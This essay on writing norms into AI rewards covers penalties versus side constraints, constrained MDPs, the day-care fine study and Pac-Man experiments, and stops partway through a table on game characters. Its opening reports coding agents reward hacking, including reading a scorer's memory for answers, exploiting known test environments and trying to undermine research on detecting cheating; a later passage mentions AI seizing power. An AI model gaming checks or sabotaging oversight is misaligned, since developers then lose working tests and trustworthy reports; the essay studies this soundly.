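Developers of coding agents rely heavily on automated tests, because these agents write more code than people can review. People expect a programmer to pass the tests by solving the problem, but the tests can't always check that. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of AI research tasks. In one run, it was supposed to write a fast program but instead searched the computer's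 memory for the answer the scoring software had already computed. On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs. METR suggested that this might be because the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no every time. This suggests that o3 could identify the behaviour as unwanted, much like the agents in Unfinished-Bench that wrote out a rule before breaking it.

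The problem persists in newer models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests can mislead a developer, but it is weaker evidence of cheating, because a program written in good faith can also fail when its parts have to work together.

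*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined what agents did during their attempts at tasks. The researchers were building training tasks, not looking for cheating. They wanted tasks that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others, because it learns little from those it always solves or always fails. On these hard problems, leading models tended to get hold of the answer instead of working it out. Models differed in how often they did this and how far they went, and some recognised that they were in a test environment while they exploited it. These tasks are harder than most everyday work, so the results don't show how often a typical user's agent cheats. But developers prefer such tasks for training, where a successful cheat earns a reward and becomes more likely next time.

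What a model learns from that reward can affect its behaviour beyond tests. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first taught a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. At about the same point in training as it learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated behaviour, such as whether it would cooperate with malicious users. In 12% of one set of runs, it tried to undermine research meant to detect cheating.

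After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats but often still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was more effective. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model learns to associate cheating with other bad conduct when it cheats against its developers' wishes, and that permission to cheat prevents this.

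The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it is common, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they would work. Even so, the result makes an unstated norm against cheating more important than it would seem from the test scores alone. Giving the model permission to cheat limits what else it learns but doesn't stop it from cheating, so developers still have to find and fix the faulty tests.

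## Why a fixed penalty acts as a price

Even if a designer closed every loophole in a reward, the norm would still be one term in a sum. An agent that never fakes compliance or walks in circles can break the norm openly whenever doing so earns more reward than the penalty subtracts. Whether this matters depends on the kind of norm the designer intended.

### A limit on action or a goal

Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state and makes respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what a state does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. In Nozick's view, rights limit what each person may do, even when violating one would prevent more violations elsewhere. He rejected treating rights as a goal and minimizing the total number of violations,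 which he called a "utilitarianism of rights".

Pomona College's teaching notes illustrate the difference with a sheriff facing a riot that will kill ten innocent people unless he executes one innocent person. If the goal is to minimise the deaths of innocents, he should carry out the execution, at least if there are no other consequences to consider. He may not do so if the right not to be killed is a side constraint. He may save the ten by any permitted means, but according to the notes, Nozick doesn't think he has to, so the sheriff faces no conflict between two duties.

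A penalty term makes a norm into a goal. Let T(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, V(π) the expected number of times it breaks the norm, and w the penalty weight. The agent maximises T(π) − wV(π), so it prefers a policy π′ with more violations to a policy π with fewer whenever

T(π′) − T(π) > w[V(π′) − V(π)]

A fixed penalty of w points per violation lets the agent trade violations for task return. It will commit one more violation whenever doing so gains more than w points. A side constraint allows no such trade, because it removes every policy that breaks the norm and leaves the agent to choose the best of the rest.

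It also matters whose violations the penalty counts. Suppose a dog is about to run through three flower beds, and the parcel robot can stop it by crossing one. If the designer deducts 4 points for each trampled bed, whoever tramples it, the robot loses 4 by crossing and 12 by staying on the path. It crosses, for the same reason that the goal-driven sheriff executes a prisoner. If the penalty covers only the robot's own steps, it loses 4 by crossing and nothing by staying, so it stays. Counting only the agent's own acts brings the penalty closer to Nozick's idea, but the robot will still trample a bed if doing so earns it more than 4 points.

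Richard Arneson disputes that rights are as strict as Nozick made them. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), he accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick himself left open whether a constraint could give way to avert a catastrophe. If rights resist trade-offs only to some extent, a large fixed penalty might be a reasonable way to represent them. The designer would still have to set the penalty correctly and adjust it as circumstances change.

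### How the same penalty stops working

In the original garden, a penalty of 4 points is enough to keep the robot out of the flower bed, because the short route saves only three steps at 1 point each. Now suppose that the robot can't abandon the delivery and loses 2 points per step instead, perhaps because the courier company has a busy week and wants faster deliveries.

| Cost per step | Flower bed, no penalty | Flower bed, penalty of 4 | Path | Better route with the penalty |
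|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Path |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 | Flower bed |

The gap between the routes has grown from 3 points to 6, which exceeds the penalty of 4. In general, the robot tramples the flowers if three times the step cost exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 4, that means any step cost above 4/3. The robot therefore tramples the flowers in busy weeks, even though nobody decided that they matter less then.

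Other changes have the same effect. If the path is two steps longer at the original step cost, the short route saves 5 points instead of 3, and the robot crosses the bed. It also crosses if a faulty camera detects trampling only half the time, because the expected penalty is then 2 and the short route is worth 4 against the path's 3. The robot can therefore stop following the norm when a designer adjusts the task, moves the robot to another garden or buys a cheaper camera, even if the penalty stays the same.

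A fixed penalty suits norms that an agent may break in an emergency, like the one about tulips. It doesn't suit the rule against knocking over pedestrians, which most people would expect a courier to follow even in busy weeks.

### Fines at the day-care centre

People, too, can treat penalties as prices. In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who were late collecting their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child who was still there. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

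For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, which the researchers had picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who came at least 10 minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The fine was small, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and illegal parking cost 75. After 12 weeks, the six centres cancelled it without explanation, and the count continued for another four weeks. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

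| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and couldn't decide between them. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they might have worried that a centre would expel a child whose parents were often late. Once the fine was in place, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once waiting had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they didn't go back to seeing it as a kindness when the price fell to zero.

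Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They noted that many American centres charge a larger fee, proportional to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In passages that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then reported an 18-week follow-up in ten centres, whose managers had agreed to let Rubinstein call them with questions. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and stayed level in the other four. It rose further after the fine ended, and it increased most among families who had often been late before the fine.

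When researchers later described the day-care situation in an online survey, they got the opposite result. Respondents expected to be late less often under a fine and to return to their old habits once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual arrival times, but the conflicting results make it unclear how often fines backfire. Imas (2021), in *A fine is a price (by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini)*, still counts the original study as part of "a uniquely important contribution" to experimental economics.

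This result applies only partly to artificial agents. Like the parents, the parcel robot will accept a small penalty for a larger benefit. But the parents may also have been reluctant to impose on a teacher, and the fine may have removed that reluctance. The robot has no such reluctance, so it won't trample more flowers with a penalty of 1 point than with no penalty. Language models might be more like the parents, because they learn many norms from human writing before any reward training, but we can't tell from an experiment on parents.

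### Very large penalties

If a 4-point penalty is too small, the designer could raise it to 1,000. No plausible per-step penalty would then make it worthwhile to cross the flower bed. But a penalty this large causes problems when the robot can't be certain of following the norm.

Suppose the path is slippery, with a 1% chance that the robot skids into the bed on the way, and that the robot can now stop at the gate for a return of 0. With a penalty of w, the three options are worth:

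| Option | Return |
|---|---|
| Cross the flower bed | 6 − w |
| Take the path | 3 − 0.01w |
| Stay at the gate | 0 |

The path is the best option if w is between about 3.03 and 300. When w is 1,000, the path is worth −7, so the robot never delivers anything. The range is wide because skids are rare. It narrows as they become more common and disappears if the robot skids on half of its trips.

As the penalty grows without limit, the agent's preferences approach a lexicographic ordering, in which it first compares policies by how often they break the norm and considers the task only to break ties. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the car stays there. Better brakes or a more urgent trip wouldn't change this unless the risk fell to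 zero.

Such a car gives unlimited weight to the goal of minimising collisions, so it isn't following a side constraint in Nozick's sense either. A sheriff who put minimising innocent deaths above everything else would execute one prisoner to save ten. A side constraint against running people over could let a careful driver leave the garage, as long as taking a very small risk doesn't count as a violation. Nozick recognised that his theory had trouble with risk, since nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk.

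### Weights that reproduce a ranking

Strict rankings and weighted sums are more closely related than they look. In 1983 Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster published a theorem on when a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ordering. Number the objectives from 0 for the least important to k for the most important, and let xᵢ be how well an option does on objective i. As Neufeld and colleagues state the result, if some option x* is best under the ordering, there is a number b₀ such that for every b ≥ b₀, x* also maximises

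x₀ + bx₁ + b²x₂ + … + bᵏxₖ

With a task and two norms, the task has weight 1, the less important norm has weight b, and the more important norm has weight b². If b is large enough, no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

The case with finitely many options and two objectives shows why. Let R be the largest difference between any two options on the lower-priority objective, and g the smallest nonzero difference on the higher-priority one. Any weight above R/g is enough. In the original garden, the two routes differ by 3 points on the task and by one violation, so the weight must exceed 3. Doubling the step cost doubles R, so the weight must then exceed 6. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one fixed penalty works in every case, because the weight needed depends on the environment and the task reward.

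When two paths differ only slightly in risk, the required weight can be very large. Say a second path is five steps longer than the first but lowers the chance of a skid from 1% to 0.9%. A strict ranking puts the longer path first, and a weighted sum does the same only if w is above 5/0.001, or 5,000. A robot with that weight will walk an extra 5,000 steps, spread over 1,000 deliveries, to prevent one skid, and it won't make any deliveries if it can stay at the gate.

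The result also depends on the available options. Suppose a robot can cut the corner of the bed by any amount x between 0 and 1, gaining x points and doing x² worth of damage. A strict ranking that puts avoiding damage first requires x = 0. An agent that maximises x − wx², where w is the weight on damage, chooses x = 1/(2w) once w is at least 1/2. A larger weight makes the cut smaller but never removes it. An agent with finitely many states and actions doesn't have this problem, because it has only finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them always maximises the weighted sum.

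### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) looked for workable penalties by experiment, using a small Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. The agent earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and the agent earns 200 points for each ghost it eats.

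The researchers invented norms about eating ghosts and penalized each violation, as in their earlier work with restraining bolts. The "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm allows only the blue one. The "hungry" norm requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and a norm called "penalty" requires it to stand still for a turn after eating one.

An earlier algorithm could calculate the penalties for a strict ranking, but it needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a fairly small environment. For Pac-Man, the researchers had a program try 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, with each penalty between 50 and 5,000. They trained five agents on each combination, had every agent play 1,000 games, and rated the combination by

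average score / maximum score + Σ bʳ × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum runs over the norms, and r is a norm's rank. They set b to 10, well below what a strict ranking would require. For example, "hungry" had rank 2 and "vegetarian" rank 1, so avoiding one percentage point more of the possible "hungry" violations counted as much as avoiding ten percentage points more of the possible "vegetarian" ones. The search took a lot of computing time. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so 500 runs of that length would take around 2,500 core-hours.

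Finally, the researchers trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games. These are the averages for the learning algorithm they had selected for each set of norms:

| Norms | Violations per game | Violations per game by agents without norms | Score | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.009 | 3.71 | 869 | 93% |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 1.85 | 1,214 | 90% |
| Hungry | 0.056 | 0.73 | 1,441 | 83% |
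| Hungry and vegan | Hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | Hungry 0.73, vegan 3.64 | 909 | 82% |
| Hungry and vegetarian | Hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 | Hungry 0.65, vegetarian 1.85 | 1,223 | 89% |

Agents without norms scored about 1,490. The vegan agents scored around 40% less and still ate a ghost about once every 110 games, even though the penalty was 1,637 points per ghost, more than eight times what a ghost is worth. Larger penalties reduced both violations and scores until both levelled off. The garage problem didn't appear here, probably because an agent can avoid nearly all ghosts while still eating the pellets.

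An agent can satisfy the "hungry" norm only by breaking the "vegan" norm, so an agent that puts "hungry" first must commit at least one vegan violation per game. The agents averaged 1.03 violations and ate more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games.

However, penalties that worked for one learning algorithm could fail badly with another. The successful agents used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. With the same penalties, agents using a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, missed the "hungry" deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The search also didn't always find the best penalties. For "hungry" and "vegetarian", another set of penalties reduced violations to 0.078 and 0.052, and the agents lost only 41 points.

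To see the effect of a stricter ranking, the researchers rated the same trials again with other values of b. As b increased, the top-rated penalties did slightly better on "hungry" and much worse on "vegetarian". This is a milder version of the car in the garage example, and it supports their case for relaxing the ranking.

But relaxing it brings back a price, since b sets how many "vegetarian" violations the designer will accept to prevent one more "hungry" violation. The designer can now state this price in violation rates, which are easier to judge than reward points, and the search converts it into penalties.

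Penalties also did fairly well against other methods. Two methods that use logical planning to correct the agent's choices averaged 0.06 and 0.19 vegan violations per game, compared with less than 0.01 for penalties. On the vegetarian norm, all the methods averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. The planning methods used less training data but needed an abstract model of the game. Penalties were less successful when agents learned from images of the maze. In that setting, training failed to produce good agents for the conflicting norms, because the agent received the penalty for missing the "hungry" deadline long after the choices that had led to it.

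### Agents that don't calculate with reward

The price argument is well supported as a description of which policy scores highest, but less so as a description of how a trained agent makes decisions. Turner, who had earlier helped develop attainable utility preservation, explained why in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would skip the pizza if it could still get the reward. Turner argued that people shouldn't expect training to produce such agents. During training, reward changes the agent's network to strengthen whatever led to the reward. The finished agent need not represent or pursue reward.

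On this account, a penalty could work more like a side constraint than the formula suggests. Each time the parcel robot enters the flower bed and loses 4 points, the training algorithm makes that step less likely. Eventually the robot takes the path without comparing 2 with 3. If the step cost doubles after training, the robot's behaviour doesn't change. Similarly, few shoppers compare the price of a loaf of bread with the expected fine for stealing it, because theft doesn't cross their minds.

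This is a serious objection, and some of the evidence supports it. For example, the utilitarian model that Tennant and colleagues trained kept cooperating out of habit even when defecting would have earned it more reward.

In 2023, however, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model to predict consequences. A planning agent that consults its reward function would take the new penalty per step into account at once and cross the bed. Critics add that a network trained by a model-free method can learn to plan internally, and that reward may be among its goals. Some think this describes people and modern language models better than Turner's account does.

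More importantly, the size of the penalty still matters during training. If it is too low, trampling earns more reward and training reinforces it. The robot then acquires a bad habit without thinking about reward. Turner makes a compatible distinction between reward hacking and pursuing reward for its own sake. The objection therefore gives some reason to hope that a well-learned norm will survive later changes in the task, but no reason to think that a badly chosen penalty will teach the norm in the first place.

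Agents sometimes still consider forbidden acts. In Unfinished-Bench, for example, some agents wrote out a rule before breaking it.

### Rewards for social motives

de Font Reaulx finds a related tension in using reinforcement learning to explain human motivation. Reward has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but it also has to be something that people try to achieve. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of future AI that learns as the brain does, thinks that human social instincts show how simple signals can produce decent motives. He has called for a field of research on designing reward functions with this purpose.

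Byrnes objects that nearly all existing rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. A designer may intend to penalise stealing, but the agent receives a penalty only when somebody detects the theft. The rewards are the same as if the rule were "don't get caught", and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn that rule instead. Similarly, the garden robot receives no penalty for trampling that the faulty camera misses, however large the penalty for detected trampling.

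Most people don't take every safe opportunity to betray a friend. Byrnes attributes this to rewards that the brain generates in response to thoughts. Imagining a friend's approval is slightly pleasant, and thinking about a friend in pain is unpleasant even if the friend is far away. He proposes that part of the brain learns to recognise thoughts about other people, but updates only when those people are physically present. As a result, getting away with betraying an absent friend doesn't teach a person that absent friends don't matter. An artificial equivalent would compute some of the reward from the agent's internal states. The robot could then incur a penalty for planning to trample the flowers, whether or not the camera was working.

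Byrnes also argues that an agent's desires can concern more than the final outcome. An agent that wants humans to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back later, while one that wants humans to remain in control could not. The second desire resembles a side constraint, since it rules out a way of reaching a permitted end. But the agent in his rough sketch scores each plan on the task and on human control, then combines the scores, perhaps with a weighted average. A weighted average could still let a good enough result on the task outweigh some loss of control.

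One suggestion in reply was to search for good reward functions by running many simulations. Byrnes answered that searching helps only if at least one candidate is good, and that researchers don't yet know how to construct a set that includes one. Searching over weights has the same limit, since no reward for compliance worked in the merchant's case.

He accepts that the strengths of different social drives would probably need tuning by trial and error. People with unusually strong or weak drives can have serious problems. An AI that did well in testing might also behave differently elsewhere, for example by caring about other AIs but not about humans.

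Designers could also make AI systems risk-averse and pay them to cooperate, which might discourage a risky attempt to seize power, whatever the systems valued. This would do little for everyday norms, because even a very risk-averse robot risks nothing by crossing a flower bed when it knows the camera is off.

Byrnes's proposal rests on a theory of the brain and concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, so no experiment has tested it yet. A reward based on an agent's internal states would also depend on measuring those states correctly, and he warns that training can fit an agent's motives so closely to a reward that the agent exploits the reward's errors. Human social motives are also an imperfect model. The parents in Haifa presumably had them, but if the study is right, a fine of 10 shekels doubled how often they came late.

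## Constraints stated separately from the reward

A designer can leave the task reward alone, count violations of a norm separately, and set a limit on the count. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that

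maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Policies that stay within every limit are feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

In the original garden, crossing the flower bed returns 6 and taking the path returns 3. Suppose the gardener tolerates trampling on at most 10% of trips. Crossing the bed has a cost of 1, taking the path has a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.1. A robot that crosses the bed with probability p has an average return of 3 + 3p and an average cost of p, so its best policy is to cross on 10% of trips, for an average return of 3.3.

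This limit still works after a change that made the fixed penalty of 4 points fail. If each step costs 2 points instead of 1 and the robot has to deliver, crossing returns 2 and the path returns −4. The best policy still crosses on 10% of trips, with an average return of −3.4, and the designer doesn't have to recalculate anything. With a limit of 0, the robot would always use the path, even in a busy week.

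### Why the right penalty isn't enough

A designer might hope to get the same result from a well-chosen penalty. With a penalty of w for each trampling, the average return is 3 + (3 − w)p, which leads to these policies:

| Penalty w | Best policy | Share of trips through the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Always cross | 100% |
| Exactly 3 | Any mixture of the two routes | Anything from 0% to 100% |
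| Above 3 | Always take the path | 0% |

The value 3 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that exactly cancels the gain from one more violation. Putting this multiplier into the reward and solving an ordinary Markov decision process isn't enough to solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, called the belief that it is enough the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. In the garden there are two such policies, one that breaks the limit and one that gives up 0.3 points per trip. With a penalty of 3, the 10% mixture is one of the best policies, but the robot has no reason to choose it over any other mixture.

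Szepesvári compared this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so she might as well always play rock. But then Bob could switch to paper and beat her. Her safe choice is to randomise too, although this doesn't increase her winnings against Bob's present strategy.

A CMDP with n constraints and finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that needs to randomise in at most n states. Even so, a company may find it hard to explain why its software chose at random how to treat a customer. Requiring a policy without randomness can greatly lower the return, and just checking whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

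The best mixture also depends on where the agent starts. If half of the robot's trips are to houses without flower beds, a limit of 10% over all trips lets it trample flowers on 20% of its trips to houses that have them.

### Fixed penalties in deep learning

In the garden, the right penalty at least makes the desired policy tie for best. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which no fixed penalty makes the desired solution even tie for best. The problem is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. Here x can represent a setting of a model, cos(x) its error on the task, and sin(x) how far it departs from a norm.

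With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted setting is x = π/6, where the error is about 0.87. A designer who uses a penalty instead minimises

cos(x) + c sin(x)

For any c of 0 or more, this sum is lowest at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the error is 0 but sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the model obeys the norm completely but the error is 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The penalty never puts the minimum at π/6, because minimizing a weighted sum can't reach a compromise on an inward bend of the trade-off curve.

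Randomising would do better here. A designer who used each end half the time would get an average error of 0.5 and an average sin(x) of 0.5, which is within the limit. The example therefore matters most when a developer has to release one model with one setting, or when the limit applies to each use of the model.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested how difficult it is to tune a penalty. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the penalty during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings from the same grid. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.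 The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows that tuning takes effort, but not that it is impossible.

The accountability argument for stated constraints doesn't depend on the mathematics. A stated limit is a claim about the model that other people can check, report and dispute, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the norm, but it looks like routine tuning. For example, a developer could start by requiring a language model to give no unsafe answers, then accept a few in exchange for more helpfulness without announcing the change. The developer could still measure the rate of unsafe answers, but there would be no stated limit to compare it with. This may be the best reason to prefer constraints for norms, because the people a norm protects rarely choose the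 weights.

### Tasks that no single reward expresses

Beyond the garden and cosine examples, researchers have asked which tasks a Markov reward can express in general. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three ways for a designer to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that some tasks in some environments have no matching Markov reward. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

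A norm about consistency shows why. Suppose the robot passes through two gates, each with a left and a right lane, and people expect it to keep to the same side throughout. If a reward makes both "left, left" and "right, right" optimal, it must make left and right equally good at each gate, so "left, right" is optimal too. The designer could reward only keeping left, but that would penalise keeping right, which the norm allows.

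Such tasks aren't rare. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a matching reward or reports that none exists. However, even if a task has a matching reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which garden the robot will enter may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

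Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as a task with several objectives requires, a weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards does too. A constrained task ranks policies by the constrained quantity until they meet the limit, and by the task reward after that. No weighted sum, and therefore no single Markov reward, reproduces this ranking unless every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than just meeting it, or the two rewards rank policies the same way.

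Under the robot's 10% limit, the policy gets steadily better as crossings fall from every trip to 10% of trips, because it breaks the limit by less. It gets worse as they fall from 10% to 0%, because it loses return for no benefit. The ranking therefore peaks at 10%. The expected return from a single reward is a straight line in p, so it can't have a peak there.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for lexicographic orderings. This doesn't contradict Sherali and Soyster's theorem, which guarantees only the same best option, not the same ranking of every policy.

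If the designer wants one particular policy that doesn't randomise, such as always taking the path, some Markov reward makes it optimal. In this garden, a penalty above 3 is enough. Skalse and Abate have a good reason to require the whole ranking to be right. Training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly. But despite these results, a designer who only needs a ban in a known environment can still write it as a penalty.

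They identified another kind of task relevant to side effects, which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as this instruction requires, but no single reward does so in every environment. Relative reachability, which penalises a robot for losing access to states it could have reached, likewise depends on how the environment works.

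### Richer states and the reward hypothesis

Defenders of reward can reply that several of these examples only need more information in the state. If the state records which lane the robot used at the first gate, a reward can penalise switching lanes at the second.

The same approach works for a limit on trampling. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips, the state includes the number of times it has trampled the flowers, and each trampling after the tenth brings a penalty of more than 3 points. The best policy crosses the bed exactly ten times and earns 330 points before discounting, again an average of 3.3 per trip, without tossing a coin. The designer still has to choose the penalty, which would have to exceed 6 points if the step cost doubled.

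Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward is enough. They started with a designer's preferences between possible histories, including random mixtures of them. Under their definitions, a Markov reward matches these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
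| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with the same third option doesn't change which is preferred |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor for that event |

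The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They are enough to guarantee that a reward function exists, but the reward may depend on the agent's entire history. With the fifth condition, the reward can be calculated from the latest step alone. The lane example violates the fifth condition, which is why extra memory repairs it.

Bowling and colleagues showed with a small example that constrained tasks can violate independence and continuity. The garden task also shows the violation of independence. The designer prefers always taking the path to always crossing the bed, because only the path stays within the 10% limit. Now suppose this choice affects only one randomly selected trip in ten, and the robot takes the path on the others. Choosing the path still returns 3, while choosing the bed returns 3.3 on average and stays within the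 limit. The designer now prefers the bed, contrary to independence.

The designer prefers crossing on 10% of trips to always taking the path, and prefers always taking the path to always crossing. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the 10% policy and always crossing to be exactly as good as the path. But every such mixture crosses on more than 10% of trips, so it ranks below the path, which violates continuity. A complete ban, treated as a strict ranking, satisfies independence but also violates continuity, because no improvement in return is worth even a tiny chance of trampling.

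*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that people can compare and measure against each other. Someone who believes the reward hypothesis can reply that any other goal is irrational. This reply is somewhat persuasive against limits on averages, since it is odd for whether trampling is acceptable today to depend on what would have happened on other days. It is less persuasive against a ban on injuring people, because many people would refuse to name a payment that makes up for an injury. Still, most of them drive, and so accept a small risk of injuring somebody to get to work.

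*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates both the 2021 and the 2022 results, and treats expressivity as only one of the questions to ask about how to write down a goal. Another is whether a person could find the right reward, since a suitable reward may exist but be too complicated to write by hand.

### Letting training set the penalty

The most common way to train an agent with constraints uses a penalty after all, but it lets the training process adjust the size. It combines the return and the cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

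L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The policy π changes to make L larger, while the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, changes to make it smaller. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ reduces L. If the policy is safely within the limit, a smaller λ does. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Start with a multiplier, usually 0.
2. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of each action.
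3. Measure the policy's average cost, J_C.
4. Add η(J_C − d) to λ, where η sets the size of the adjustment, replace λ with 0 if it has become negative, and return to step 2.

With this method, the designer chooses the limit d, and training finds the penalty. A fixed penalty is the special case where η is 0.

In the garden example, suppose η is 1 and the robot learns the best policy for each multiplier before the next adjustment. It starts by trampling on every trip, which is 0.9 above the limit, so λ rises from 0 to 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and then 3.6. The robot now takes the path, and λ falls by 0.1 each round until it is low enough for the robot to cross the bed again. After that, the robot tramples in one round out of ten, which meets the limit exactly on average. But in each round its policy is either always to trample or never to, so the designer will end up with one of those two policies when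 training stops.

Szepesvári showed this oscillation in a simulation with one state and two actions. He argued that the multiplier should adapt faster than the policy, and that nearly all papers that used different speeds for the two had them backwards. With a fast multiplier, the policy in his simulation settled on the right mixture of actions, though slowly and after worrying swings. He had not seen a complete proof that the approach works in general.

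Ramirez and colleagues found that simple adjustments of the multiplier are often enough, as in their classification task. For the cosine problem, they had to damp the adjustments, which adds another setting to tune. With enough damping, their method found the right answer at all eight limits they tested, which no fixed penalty could do. The method added about 5% to the computation in one experiment and under 2% in another.

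### Penalties and constraints in video games

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) compared fixed penalties with constraints at the game company Ubisoft, where they wanted computer-controlled characters to reach a goal in a natural-looking way. In their test arena, a character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

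They first tried penalties. They tested seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps.

| Requirements with penalties | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
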